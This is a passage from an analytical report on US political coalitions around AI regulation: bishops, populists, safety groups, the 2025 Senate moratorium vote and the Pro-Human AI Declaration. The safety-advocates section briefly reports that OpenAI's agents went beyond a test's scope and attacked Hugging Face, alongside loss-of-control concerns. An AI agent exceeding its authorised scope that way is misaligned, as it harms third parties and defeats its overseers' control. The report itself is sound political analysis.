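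In September 2026 the US Conference of Catholic Bishops set up an AI task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese covers Silicon Valley. The same day, more than a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and child-protection laws (Angelus News, *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*).

"Guardrails" is a vague term, but the bishops do read legislative text. When a House committee folded the Kids Online Safety Act into a larger package in March 2026, the USCCB (2026) wrote to the committee's leaders to object that key provisions were missing. Cantú conceded in a video, quoted in AP's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections*, that bishops "don't know much" about technology but are "learning quickly". They are learning partly from companies. Before the September visit to Congress,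 about seven experts from four technology companies spent two and a half hours with some 30 bishops. Safety advocates who want the task force to support audits would need to offer it at least as much time.

The bishops can also put pressure on companies without Congress, through investment guidelines that other Catholic institutions use too. Under the version updated in November 2026, the bishops' conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". The bishops have not yet shown which companies would fail that test.

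Safety groups have courted religious leaders for some time. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, co-sponsored the October meeting at the Vatican. In November 2025 ARI publicised a letter in which faith leaders opposed another federal attempt to override state AI laws. The letter repeated a passage of the Logos & Sofia letter word for word, and its signatories included rabbis and an officer of Liberty Counsel Action, a conservative Christian group (ARI 2025). Their opposition to a federal override does not show what they think of audits or a pause.

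### Conservative populists: who gives the orders

Conservative populists distrust both large corporations and the federal government. They see AI companies as the latest version of the social media companies that they accuse of censoring conservatives and harming children. They also worry that AI will hurt workers and communities, and that the United States will lose power if China gets the technology. Their best-known voice on AI is Steve Bannon, who spoke at the same Washington gathering as Bernie Sanders in September 2026 to press for guardrails (CBS News, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*, 2026). Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck had already signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence (Combs, *Protect what's human*, 2026).

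Other populists became concerned about AI for different reasons. In May 2025, Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, which campaigns for Trump's judicial nominees, warned that technology executives would try to take creators' copyrighted work for profit. Trump reposted the warning.

Senator Hawley's AI bills cover the widest range of subjects. Besides the bills on chatbots, layoffs and training data, he and Senator Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to put their models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. A populist senator has already sponsored a frontier rule stricter in this respect than the FRONTIER Act.

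Few populists have gone that far, and some have reason not to. Rep. Chip Roy of Texas, who leaves the House in January 2027 after running for state attorney general, belongs to the House Freedom Caucus, whose members generally want a smaller federal government. Such a conservative can oppose both a federal ban on state AI laws and a new federal AI regulator, because both move power to Washington. Populists could also fear that a regulator with authority over "harmful" AI output would become a regulator of speech. These conservatives would more easily accept a bill that confines testing to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control than one that covers harm in general.

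#### The Alliance for a Better Future

The most organised group in this constituency is the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched on 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published a legislative framework that many child-safety advocates found too weak. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of spending millions to obtain "regulatory and legal amnesty" and to eliminate state protections, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. The Alliance announced plans to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on advertising and on lobbying in Washington and the states, but this does not show how much it went on to spend.

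Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a think tank that argues for a more worker-friendly conservatism, chairs the Alliance's policy council. Mitchell (2026), in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, counts nine organisations on the council and names four: the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project, the Family Policy Alliance and the Institute for Family Studies. Axios and Fox News also listed the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank in Washington, but Mitchell's article, published in an outlet that Heritage founded, carries a correction stating that Heritage is not a member. An organiser should confirm a coalition's membership with the members themselves, because a wrong name can make a congressional office trust the organiser much less.

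The Alliance also released a poll by OnMessage Public Strategies, a political consulting firm that works for Republicans. The poll found that 83% of voters were concerned about the development of AI, 81% supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children, and 77% preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no AI restrictions. The Alliance is a campaign group and released the poll to support its launch, and the last question compares protecting children with a position that few candidates would openly take.

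Independent polling also shows general worry about AI. An AP-NORC survey in September 2026, cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". Neither poll shows how voters would choose if safety rules meant slower growth or an advantage for China.

Kelly describes the Alliance as both pro-innovation and pro-family. Macias (2026), in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*, quotes a hope for "great AI with American values, not just Silicon Valley values". This suggests that the Alliance wants to shape the industry and would be unlikely to join a campaign to freeze development. Its demands centre on protecting children and keeping state laws. It could conceivably accept the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which preempted new state rules on catastrophic risk but not state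 laws on minors. Most safety advocates could not accept that, so a bargain on these terms might split the two groups.

Populists are only one part of the conservative movement. In January 2026 a group of free-market organisations urged Congress in a letter to override certain state AI laws for a limited time, arguing that fragmented regulation threatens national security (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). The White House sides with them, and Mitchell reports that its staff tried at least twice to kill state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida. A Republican legislator who votes with the Alliance may therefore have to oppose both the party's free-market wing and the president.

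### Safety advocates: losing control

AI safety advocates fear two kinds of catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues an aim its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it in time. The other is catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to build a biological weapon or attack essential computer systems.

The fear of losing control has become harder to dismiss since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents went beyond the scope of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that a swarm of more capable agents, no better aligned with human values, could have done catastrophic damage. He also worried, Angelus News reports, that AI is increasingly able to build its own successors, and that this process could move faster than people can understand the results. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist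 at Berkeley, compares the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette.

Among advocates who agree on all of this, some want to inspect and regulate the companies while development continues, and others want development to stop.

#### Audits and reporting

Encode and ARI belong to the first camp. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. In a September 2026 letter, ARI asked the Senate for mandatory federal standards and independent evaluation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a newer organisation, supports audits for every frontier developer. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told the AP that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful, and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're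 doing".

Purser's remark supports auditing now, while auditors can still learn something, but it also supports the other camp's main objection to audits. If nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does, an auditor may certify only that the paperwork is in order. Supporters of audits can answer that incident reports and outside access would give officials the evidence to justify stopping a model later. They also think they can win. Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

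In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomes the statement as a first step but calls a pause button "a wholly inadequate response" to an industry whose aim is to replace human labour. On that view, the aim would be objectionable even if the technology were proven safe.

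#### Halting development

Three organisations mean different things by a "halt". ControlAI, which began in Britain, lobbies legislators to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which would still allow less advanced AI. PauseAI, a protest movement that started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can show they are safe. Irreplaceable, an American group, wants to freeze all frontier development.

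Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, and its staff include veterans of climate campaigns. It organised a national walkout for 20 October. In the first week of December it began a seven-figure campaign modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. But Congress would first have to pass the pause, over the objections of companies and a president who oppose much milder rules.

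Irreplaceable's own documents describe a longer campaign. *Our Plan* schedules a coalition of workers, parents, faith leaders and others for 2027, pressure on candidates in 2028, and binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. The group's home page promises supporters "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and defines the slowdown as preventing systems that pose existential risks, which is narrower than a freeze on all frontier systems. A union or church considering an endorsement should ask which of the two it would be endorsing.

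Most of the organisations behind the October walkout are on the left. The partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Public Citizen, Food & Water Watch and Schools Drop ICE. National Nurses United is also a partner, so at least one union will publicly support a halt. None of the eighteen partners is a church body, although The Nation's *Freeze AI!* cites a history of the 1980s movement that ranks religious groups as its most significant backers. A populist who opposes AI companies might still refuse to march with these partners solely because they disagree on immigration.

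Protos, a news site hostile to the effective altruism movement, which has provided much AI safety funding, reports that Irreplaceable pays its organisers $2,000 a week and does not disclose its donors, and that one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. One critic quoted there called the campaign astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign presented as a grassroots one. Paid organisers are common in politics, and paying them does not show that the students who walked out were insincere. The hidden donors are a bigger liability, because members of the coalition complain that a few rich people are deciding everyone's future.

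Conservative writers have attacked the idea of a halt. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, treats that movement as an embarrassing model. The Free Beacon's more substantial *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but doubts that a treaty could contain them. It argues that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American protection did more than the treaty to keep allies from building their own. Supporters of a treaty can reply that four in more than fifty years is a small number, but they still have to explain how inspectors would detect a forbidden training run, which is easier to hide than a nuclear test.

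Safety advocates also recruit people with messages that have little to do with their main fear. The Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on the "Protect What's Human" advertisements of early 2026. In the two that Combs describes, the narrators talk about childhood friendships and the hands that built America. Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign. These advertisements can widen support for regulating AI, but a viewer who responds to them may well want a law on chatbots and care little about audits of frontier models.

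### What each could give up

None of these groups has published a list of concessions, so the last two columns below are inferences from what each has signed, sponsored or said.

| Group | Law it asks for | Would probably refuse | Might concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic bishops | Child protection; human oversight of hiring and weapons; general guardrails on development | Legal status for machines; life-or-death decisions by machines | Weapons left to separate legislation or international talks |
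| Evangelicals | State authority over AI; chatbot guardrails; action on explicit images | A ban on state AI laws | Technical details of frontier rules, such as thresholds and audit schedules |
| Conservative populists | Child protection; state authority; in Hawley's case, federal testing before release | Legal immunity for companies; a regulator with power over speech | Limits on state frontier laws, if laws protecting minors survive |
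| Safety advocates for audits | Mandatory standards, audits and incident reports | A voluntary system; a ceiling without strong federal duties | Licensing, and a halt to development |
| Safety advocates for a halt | A ban on superintelligence, a treaty or a freeze | A law that they think would make the race look safe | A temporary pause instead of a permanent ban, for those who mainly want time |

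Southern Baptists do not appear in the table because their resolutions make no specific legal demand. Their support for a bill would depend on how the ERLC interprets it.

### The same clause for different reasons

Groups can support the same clause for contradictory reasons. For example, a Catholic bishop and a member of PauseAI could both support requiring developers to keep the technical means to shut a system down, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. The bishop might believe that a machine is only a tool and can never take on moral responsibility, while the PauseAI member might fear that it will become an agent with its own goals, more capable than the people who made it. This disagreement need not affect their support, because engineers can test whether the system stops, and the result is the same for both. Drafters can protect the agreement by keeping the reasons out of the bill's "findings",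 the opening passage in which Congress explains why it is acting. They would also need to address separately which official may order a shutdown, since a populist might accept the switch but distrust the official.

A pause is different because the text has to state when it ends. The Sanders and Casar bill would end it once a federal safety agency exists. PauseAI would end it when developers can show that their systems are safe. Aroneanu wants time for Congress to write good laws, and the laws in Irreplaceable's plan cover work and civil freedoms as well as catastrophic risk. A small-government conservative could vote against the bill because of the new agency. Whichever condition the drafters choose, the pause will end before some supporters' complaints are addressed. If the drafters leave the condition out, the pause becomes a permanent ban, and they lose the people who only wanted more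 time.

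## Uniting to stop a law: the 99–1 Senate vote of July 2025

In the summer of 2025, parents, unions, musicians, churches, conservative populists and AI safety advocates together opposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Despite that margin, the moratorium seemed to have enough support to pass on the morning before the vote, and it might well have passed if one senator had kept to a deal.

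### A ban inside a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2024. The House Energy and Commerce Committee added one on 13 May 2025 to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the package of tax cuts and spending at the centre of President Trump's agenda. The original clause, which Hung (2026) quotes, barred states and localities from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term extended the ban to software that screens job applicants or sets rents. The committee later exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

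Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, a Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted on 3 June that she had not known the moratorium was in it. She threatened to vote no if the Senate sent the bill back with the clause intact. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so party leaders had to take her threat seriously.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not comply with dozens of conflicting state laws and still compete with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). At a House hearing, a US Chamber of Commerce official said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. Obernolte complained that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks"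 and had obstructed a federal privacy law for the same reason. Trahan, who later joined Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act, replied that consumers expected Congress to restrain technology companies, not to give them "blanket immunity".

The existing burden was smaller than some supporters implied. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* refers to more than 1,000 AI-related laws "popping up across the nation". Stanford researchers cited by The Markup counted 131 AI regulations states had enacted since 2016, so most of the thousand were presumably bills that had not become law. Companies still had reason to worry about more of them passing.

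To get the House clause past the Senate's Byrd rule, Commerce Committee chair Senator Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal money. States that enforced AI laws would lose access to a $42 billion broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this approach. Cruz then narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

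The rewrite solved the procedural problem but created a political one. Opponents warned that a state that took the new money and then enforced an AI law could still lose its original broadband grant, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that the tactic backfired. The risk gave rural states a reason to object even if they had no interest in AI. Steve Bannon told his conservative audience that Cruz would force Republican states to choose between protecting their citizens and giving them internet access.

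### Objections from Republican states

Democrats were expected to oppose the moratorium together, so the most important objections came from Republican officials. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in asking Congress to remove it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected. The 260 state lawmakers who signed a letter opposing it were almost evenly divided by party, with 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

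The governors praised the rest of the bill and asked Congress to drop only this provision. A Republican senator could therefore side with them without opposing the president's main piece of legislation.

Some of these officials had just written the laws that the moratorium would have suspended. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had passed an AI law to protect children and would not meet again for two years. If Congress blocked the law, Texas could do nothing about it until then.

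Megan Garcia wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". NewsGuild-CWA (2025), a journalists' union, told senators that it did not oppose AI and had more than three dozen contracts with employers covering its use, but wanted states to remain free to regulate it. The Teamsters, the NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals and the Heritage Foundation also opposed the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the measure a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

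### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from imitating a performer's voice with AI, and she was the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act. She objected to the moratorium's effect on laws like these but was willing to accept a narrower version. In the last week of June, Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) described her proposal for a two-year moratorium with exemptions for civil lawsuits and children's online safety. Cruz dismissed it, warning that any Republican who voted to remove his provision would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

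On Sunday 29 June the two senators agreed on a five-year moratorium. Their text listed several kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought doing so would make Cruz more likely to advance the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

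The exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, a legal analysis published at 9:55 that evening for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition would probably defeat the exemptions. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate by design. The position of a comma suggested that the condition applied to every kind of law on the list, not just the last item, judge-made common law. Common law is too general to single out AI anyway. Arnold and Bullock granted that a court might read the text differently. But companies would probably be able to sue to block enforcement, so Tennessee would have had to defend its law in court before it could rely on it.

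R Street read the same words differently. It thought the exemptions merely confirmed that generally applicable laws were safe, and that states were more likely to stretch them into AI regulation under another name. Only a lawsuit could settle which reading was right. That uncertainty was enough for the opponents, because musicians and parents already had working laws and would have had to go to court to keep them.

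Advocacy groups took the analysis to senators on Monday. ARI called the condition a loophole. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes Common Sense Media's complaint that the senators had developed the new language "without our input". It also includes statements from a dockworkers' union with more than 40,000 members, screen and television writers, highway-safety campaigners and the United Church of Christ's media ministry. The Democratic staff who compiled it had an incentive to make the opposition look broad, but these groups do not usually lobby on the same clause.

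Meanwhile, Mike Davis of the Article III Project persuaded Bannon to devote part of that morning's *War Room* broadcast to the moratorium. They called it "AI amnesty" and told listeners to phone their senators. By Davis's count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Bannon also phoned Blackburn to offer support if she abandoned the deal.

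### Monday night

At about 8 p.m. on 30 June, Blackburn announced that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the provision. An hour after her statement, Blackburn filed her own, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Its operative text was "Strike section 40012". Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them as sponsors.

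The amendment needed a simple majority. Axios (2025) calculated that evening that if every Democrat voted for it, four Republicans had to join them. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, who had openly opposed the moratorium, and Blackburn brought the count to 50–50. A tie would have left the moratorium in the bill unless the vice-president voted to remove it, but Collins became the fourth Republican to support the amendment.

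Cruz still hoped to recover. He later said Trump had told him that the compromise was "a terrific agreement", and lobbyists for the moratorium expected the president to endorse it publicly at about one in the morning. Davis had been asking the White House to stay out. No endorsement came, and Cruz withdrew the compromise. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the section. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against striking it, and Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The budget bill passed the Senate 51–50 without the provision, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

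### Who signed the letters

Two widely signed letters to senators show who made up the coalition. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised the 25 June letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI led the 30 June letter, which responded to the Blackburn–Cruz text. The Senate Commerce Committee published the second letter. The counts below are approximate because some signers belong in more than one row. Musicians' and actors' unions are counted as unions.

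| Constituency | Signers, 25 June | Signers, 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, parents, and campaigns against trafficking and sexual abuse | 4 | about 70 |
| Unions and union councils | 16 | 2 |
| Music and other arts groups | 9 | 4 |
| Religious and conservative family groups | 2 | 5 |
| AI safety | 2 | 3 |
| Consumer, civil-rights, privacy, environmental and other groups | about 110 | about 50 |

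Only about two dozen organisations signed both letters. The earlier letter came mostly from the left and had no recognisably conservative signer. Its two religious signers were the United Church of Christ's media ministry and an interfaith group that campaigns on corporate responsibility. The later letter dealt mainly with children, which brought in the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for Arizona Policy and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. On most other subjects, these groups would have been unlikely to sign beside Planned Parenthood's usual allies. The later letter also attracted far fewer unions.

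ARI, Encode, Common Sense Media, the American Federation of Teachers and the Future of Music Coalition were among the groups on both lists. An organiser looking for people who can speak to both halves of the coalition could start with them. Very few of the names came from AI safety groups, but two such groups were among the four organisations that led the letter of 30 June.

The number of signers is a poor measure of the coalition's strength. A bereaved family's foundation and a national union each count as one signer, and signing takes almost no effort. The lists also leave out the Republican governors and Bannon's audience, who probably had more influence over Republican senators than most of the organisations did.

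### What the 99 votes measured

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that wanted to preempt state laws, has given the most plausible explanation of the lopsided result. He says Blackburn's withdrawal threw the Republicans into disorder, so their leaders arranged a vote that was meant to be unanimous, to reunite them before the final vote on the budget bill. He called the real contest "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Chilson had an interest in making his side's defeat look narrow, but *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary by an opponent of the moratorium with no such interest, also accepts his account.

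Even the single vote against the amendment is weak evidence of a position on AI. Tillis opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced his retirement, and the same commentary attributes his vote to a policy of rejecting every amendment.

Senators' positions before the vote are better evidence. Four Republicans had publicly committed to removing the moratorium, and Woolf also counts Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. With a united Democratic caucus, that makes 51 or 52 votes, a bare majority. Cruz claimed afterwards that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He too was protecting his reputation, but Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, also said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

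Cruz's concessions during June also suggest that he faced pressure from more than a few isolated critics. He halved the period, reduced the money at stake from $42 billion to $500 million, and added exemptions for children and performers.

It is harder to tell whose pressure worked. Republican staff, technology lobbyists and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute credited Bannon and Davis, though Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited the range of advocacy groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* emphasizes Cantwell's weeks of work with state officials. All these efforts reached Blackburn's office within about 24 hours, so nobody can separate their effects. They also depended on each other, since the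 lawyers found the flaw in the text and groups with credibility on children and music could tell her that it mattered to them.

The vote is less encouraging for frontier AI rules than the 99–1 result suggests. Blackburn agreed to a five-year ban on state AI laws when she believed it would still let states protect children and performers. The exemptions did not protect state laws on catastrophic risk. The day before the vote, Transformer's editor said that AI safety advocates kept losing every major fight. Afterward, he called the outcome a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. He bet that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047, a California bill on extreme risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have passed.

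Nobody can test that bet, and it may be too pessimistic, because Bannon and Hawley have both supported strict rules for advanced AI since then. But it does show how the other side can divide the coalition. An exemption for children and performers with no burden test attached might have kept Blackburn, whose vote was the one that mattered.

### Why refusal was easy

A blocking coalition does not have to write anything together. Each group could look up which of its own state laws the moratorium would suspend and ask senators to leave that law alone. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, gave them a list:

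- Performers had the ELVIS Act and a similar law in Illinois.
- Women whose faces appeared in fake sexual images could sue under state laws such as Washington's.
- Public employees in New York had a law that stopped state agencies from displacing them with automated systems.
- Tenants in Colorado and several cities had bans on rent-setting software.
- Consumers in 17 states could opt out of automated profiling, and those states included Texas, Tennessee and Montana as well as California.
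- Candidates in Montana and Arizona had protection against deceptive AI-made videos of them.

Cantwell's staff acknowledged that some of these laws might have survived. The moratorium may not have covered laws on digital replicas, for instance. But groups had little reason to wait and see which laws would survive.

Combining many of these laws in one federal bill would have caused a fight. A conservative family group may not want to regulate landlords' software, and a tenants' group may worry about age checks on chatbots. Leaving the states alone let both groups keep the laws they had. In their 25 June letter, the signatories acknowledged disagreements, writing that there were other parts of the budget bill "on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other".

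Safety advocates, by contrast, were mostly defending the states' freedom to pass laws like California's SB 53 in future, since SB 53 itself did not become law until that September. They could still use arguments about children and music without misrepresenting the moratorium, because it would have blocked state laws on both. According to the commentary that accepted Chilson's account, a person opposing a bad bill can point to everything wrong with it, including harms that are not their main concern, whereas a person promoting a bill has to say what it is for. Its author was still unhappy that almost nobody in the debate had mentioned how to govern advanced AI over the long run.

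Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said afterwards, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." She said the harder question was what they did want (AI Now Institute, *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*).

### The cost of winning

Blackburn's change of mind damaged her standing with the colleagues she needed to pass her own bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios's *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the bill, because House and Senate members had seen her abandon an agreement with Cruz, who chaired the committee handling it. A senior Democratic aide thought instead that the defeat had weakened Cruz. The bill is still not law, but the broken deal is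 at most part of the reason, because House Republican leaders already disliked how the bill treated online content.

This hurt parents' groups more than the rest of the coalition. They had asked Blackburn to reject the compromise, and her bill for children then had to go through Cruz. Organisers who urge a sponsor to break a deal should first find out what else the sponsor needs from the other side, and which of their own members will lose out if relations break down.

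### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption soon resumed their effort. Within days of the vote, Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said "we're still gonna work it". In November 2025 House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Provisions in that bill are hard to defeat because a senator who wants to stop one may have to hold up the whole bill.

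This time Trump openly supported a ban. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that on 18 November he complained of "overregulation by the States" and called for a single federal standard. The opponents reassembled, and on 19 November more than 250 organisations signed a letter organised by Demand Progress. Its paragraph listing the protections that a ban would cancel repeated the June letter almost word for word. Demand Progress could reuse its argument because the coalition was opposing the same thing. Its policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, also reminded Congress that it had "already overwhelmingly rejected this kind of ban". The 99–1 vote was useful to cite in November, although it had overstated the opposition in July.

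State officials also opposed the ban again. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State*, 2025), and more than 270 state lawmakers objected. Republican governors Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida criticized the push for it (Justin, *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*). A group of House members, including Matsui (2025), opposed both the ban and a draft executive order circulating at the same time.

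Congress left the ban out of the final defence bill, which became law in December 2025. Congress held no separate vote on it, so nobody knows how many members would have supported it. Senators can filibuster a defence bill, unlike a reconciliation bill, so Democrats had more power over the text than in July. Still, the coalition had held together against a ban that the president publicly wanted, whereas in July he had kept quiet until the vote was over.

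Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws that same month. By June 2026, another 203 state legislators were objecting to the three-year limit on state laws in Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

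## Choosing the form of a joint demand

The groups that defeated the moratorium never had to say what they wanted instead, but groups that want to pass a law must bring Congress a common request. This request can take four forms: a set of shared principles, one simple demand, an omnibus bill with a provision for each group, or separate bills that the groups promise to lobby for on each other's behalf. AI campaigners have tried each form to some extent since October 2025, but none had produced a federal law by December 2026. The forms differ mainly in how much the groups must agree on before they can start.

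### Shared principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published in March, is the broadest list of principles so far. Its 33 principles cover human control, concentration of power, family and childhood, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch announcement, the participants wrote the declaration at several in-person workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

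The Declaration offers safety advocates an off-switch for powerful systems and independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones. It offers parents testing of chatbots before release, including for whether they increase suicidal thinking, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. Religious conservatives get a refusal of legal personhood for machines, and populists get opposition to monopolies and bailouts.

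Workers and artists got less from the Declaration. It calls for broad sharing of AI's benefits and democratic support for major changes to work, but not for a right to bargain over AI or a duty to report layoffs. It would let people remove their personal data from training sets, which is much narrower than the consent that artists want for their work. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed even though the text doesn't specifically address voice replicas.

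The signers range from the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders to the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and PauseAI. Steve Bannon, Megan Garcia and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed as individuals, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The AFL-CIO's technology institute signed, but the federation itself did not. Walter Kim signed under his title as president of the National Association of Evangelicals, but the association is not on the list of organisations. Anyone who cites such a list to a senator should check whether each signer had authority to commit their organisation's members.

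The number of organisations on the list means little, because the list includes a travel website and a river club as well as national unions, and several names appear twice.

By a rough count, fifteen of the 33 principles describe something a court could enforce after more drafting, such as labels on AI-generated content. Others, such as "Genuine Value Creation", have no obvious legal meaning. The Declaration also leaves out two subjects that divide its signers, China and whether federal law should override state law. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy. A reservation like that helps a drafter anticipate one of the first disputes.

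The principles poll well. In a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred a vision of AI under human control, including 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters, while 10% preferred fast progress with few heavy rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). The margin of error was 4.7 points. But the institute was testing its own principles, and the popular option combined human control with child protection, privacy and corporate accountability. Respondents did not have to weigh any of these against slower growth or higher prices, as legislators will have to.

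On 15 September 2026 the institute brought many of the same people to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people attended, including actors, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders announced his bill with Casar to ban superintelligence. Bannon spoke next and told the audience, "We're not doomers." Both men attacked the power of technology executives, but they took opposite approaches to China, and NPR saw little sign of agreement on how to regulate AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that the other speakers largely wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on what they should be.

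Six months after the Declaration, its supporters could fill a ballroom but had no common bill. Still, the effort had some value. People who had met at the workshops would presumably return each other's calls when a real bill appeared, and Sanders gained a mixed audience for his. But the signatures shouldn't be counted as votes for a common bill, because nobody had written one yet.

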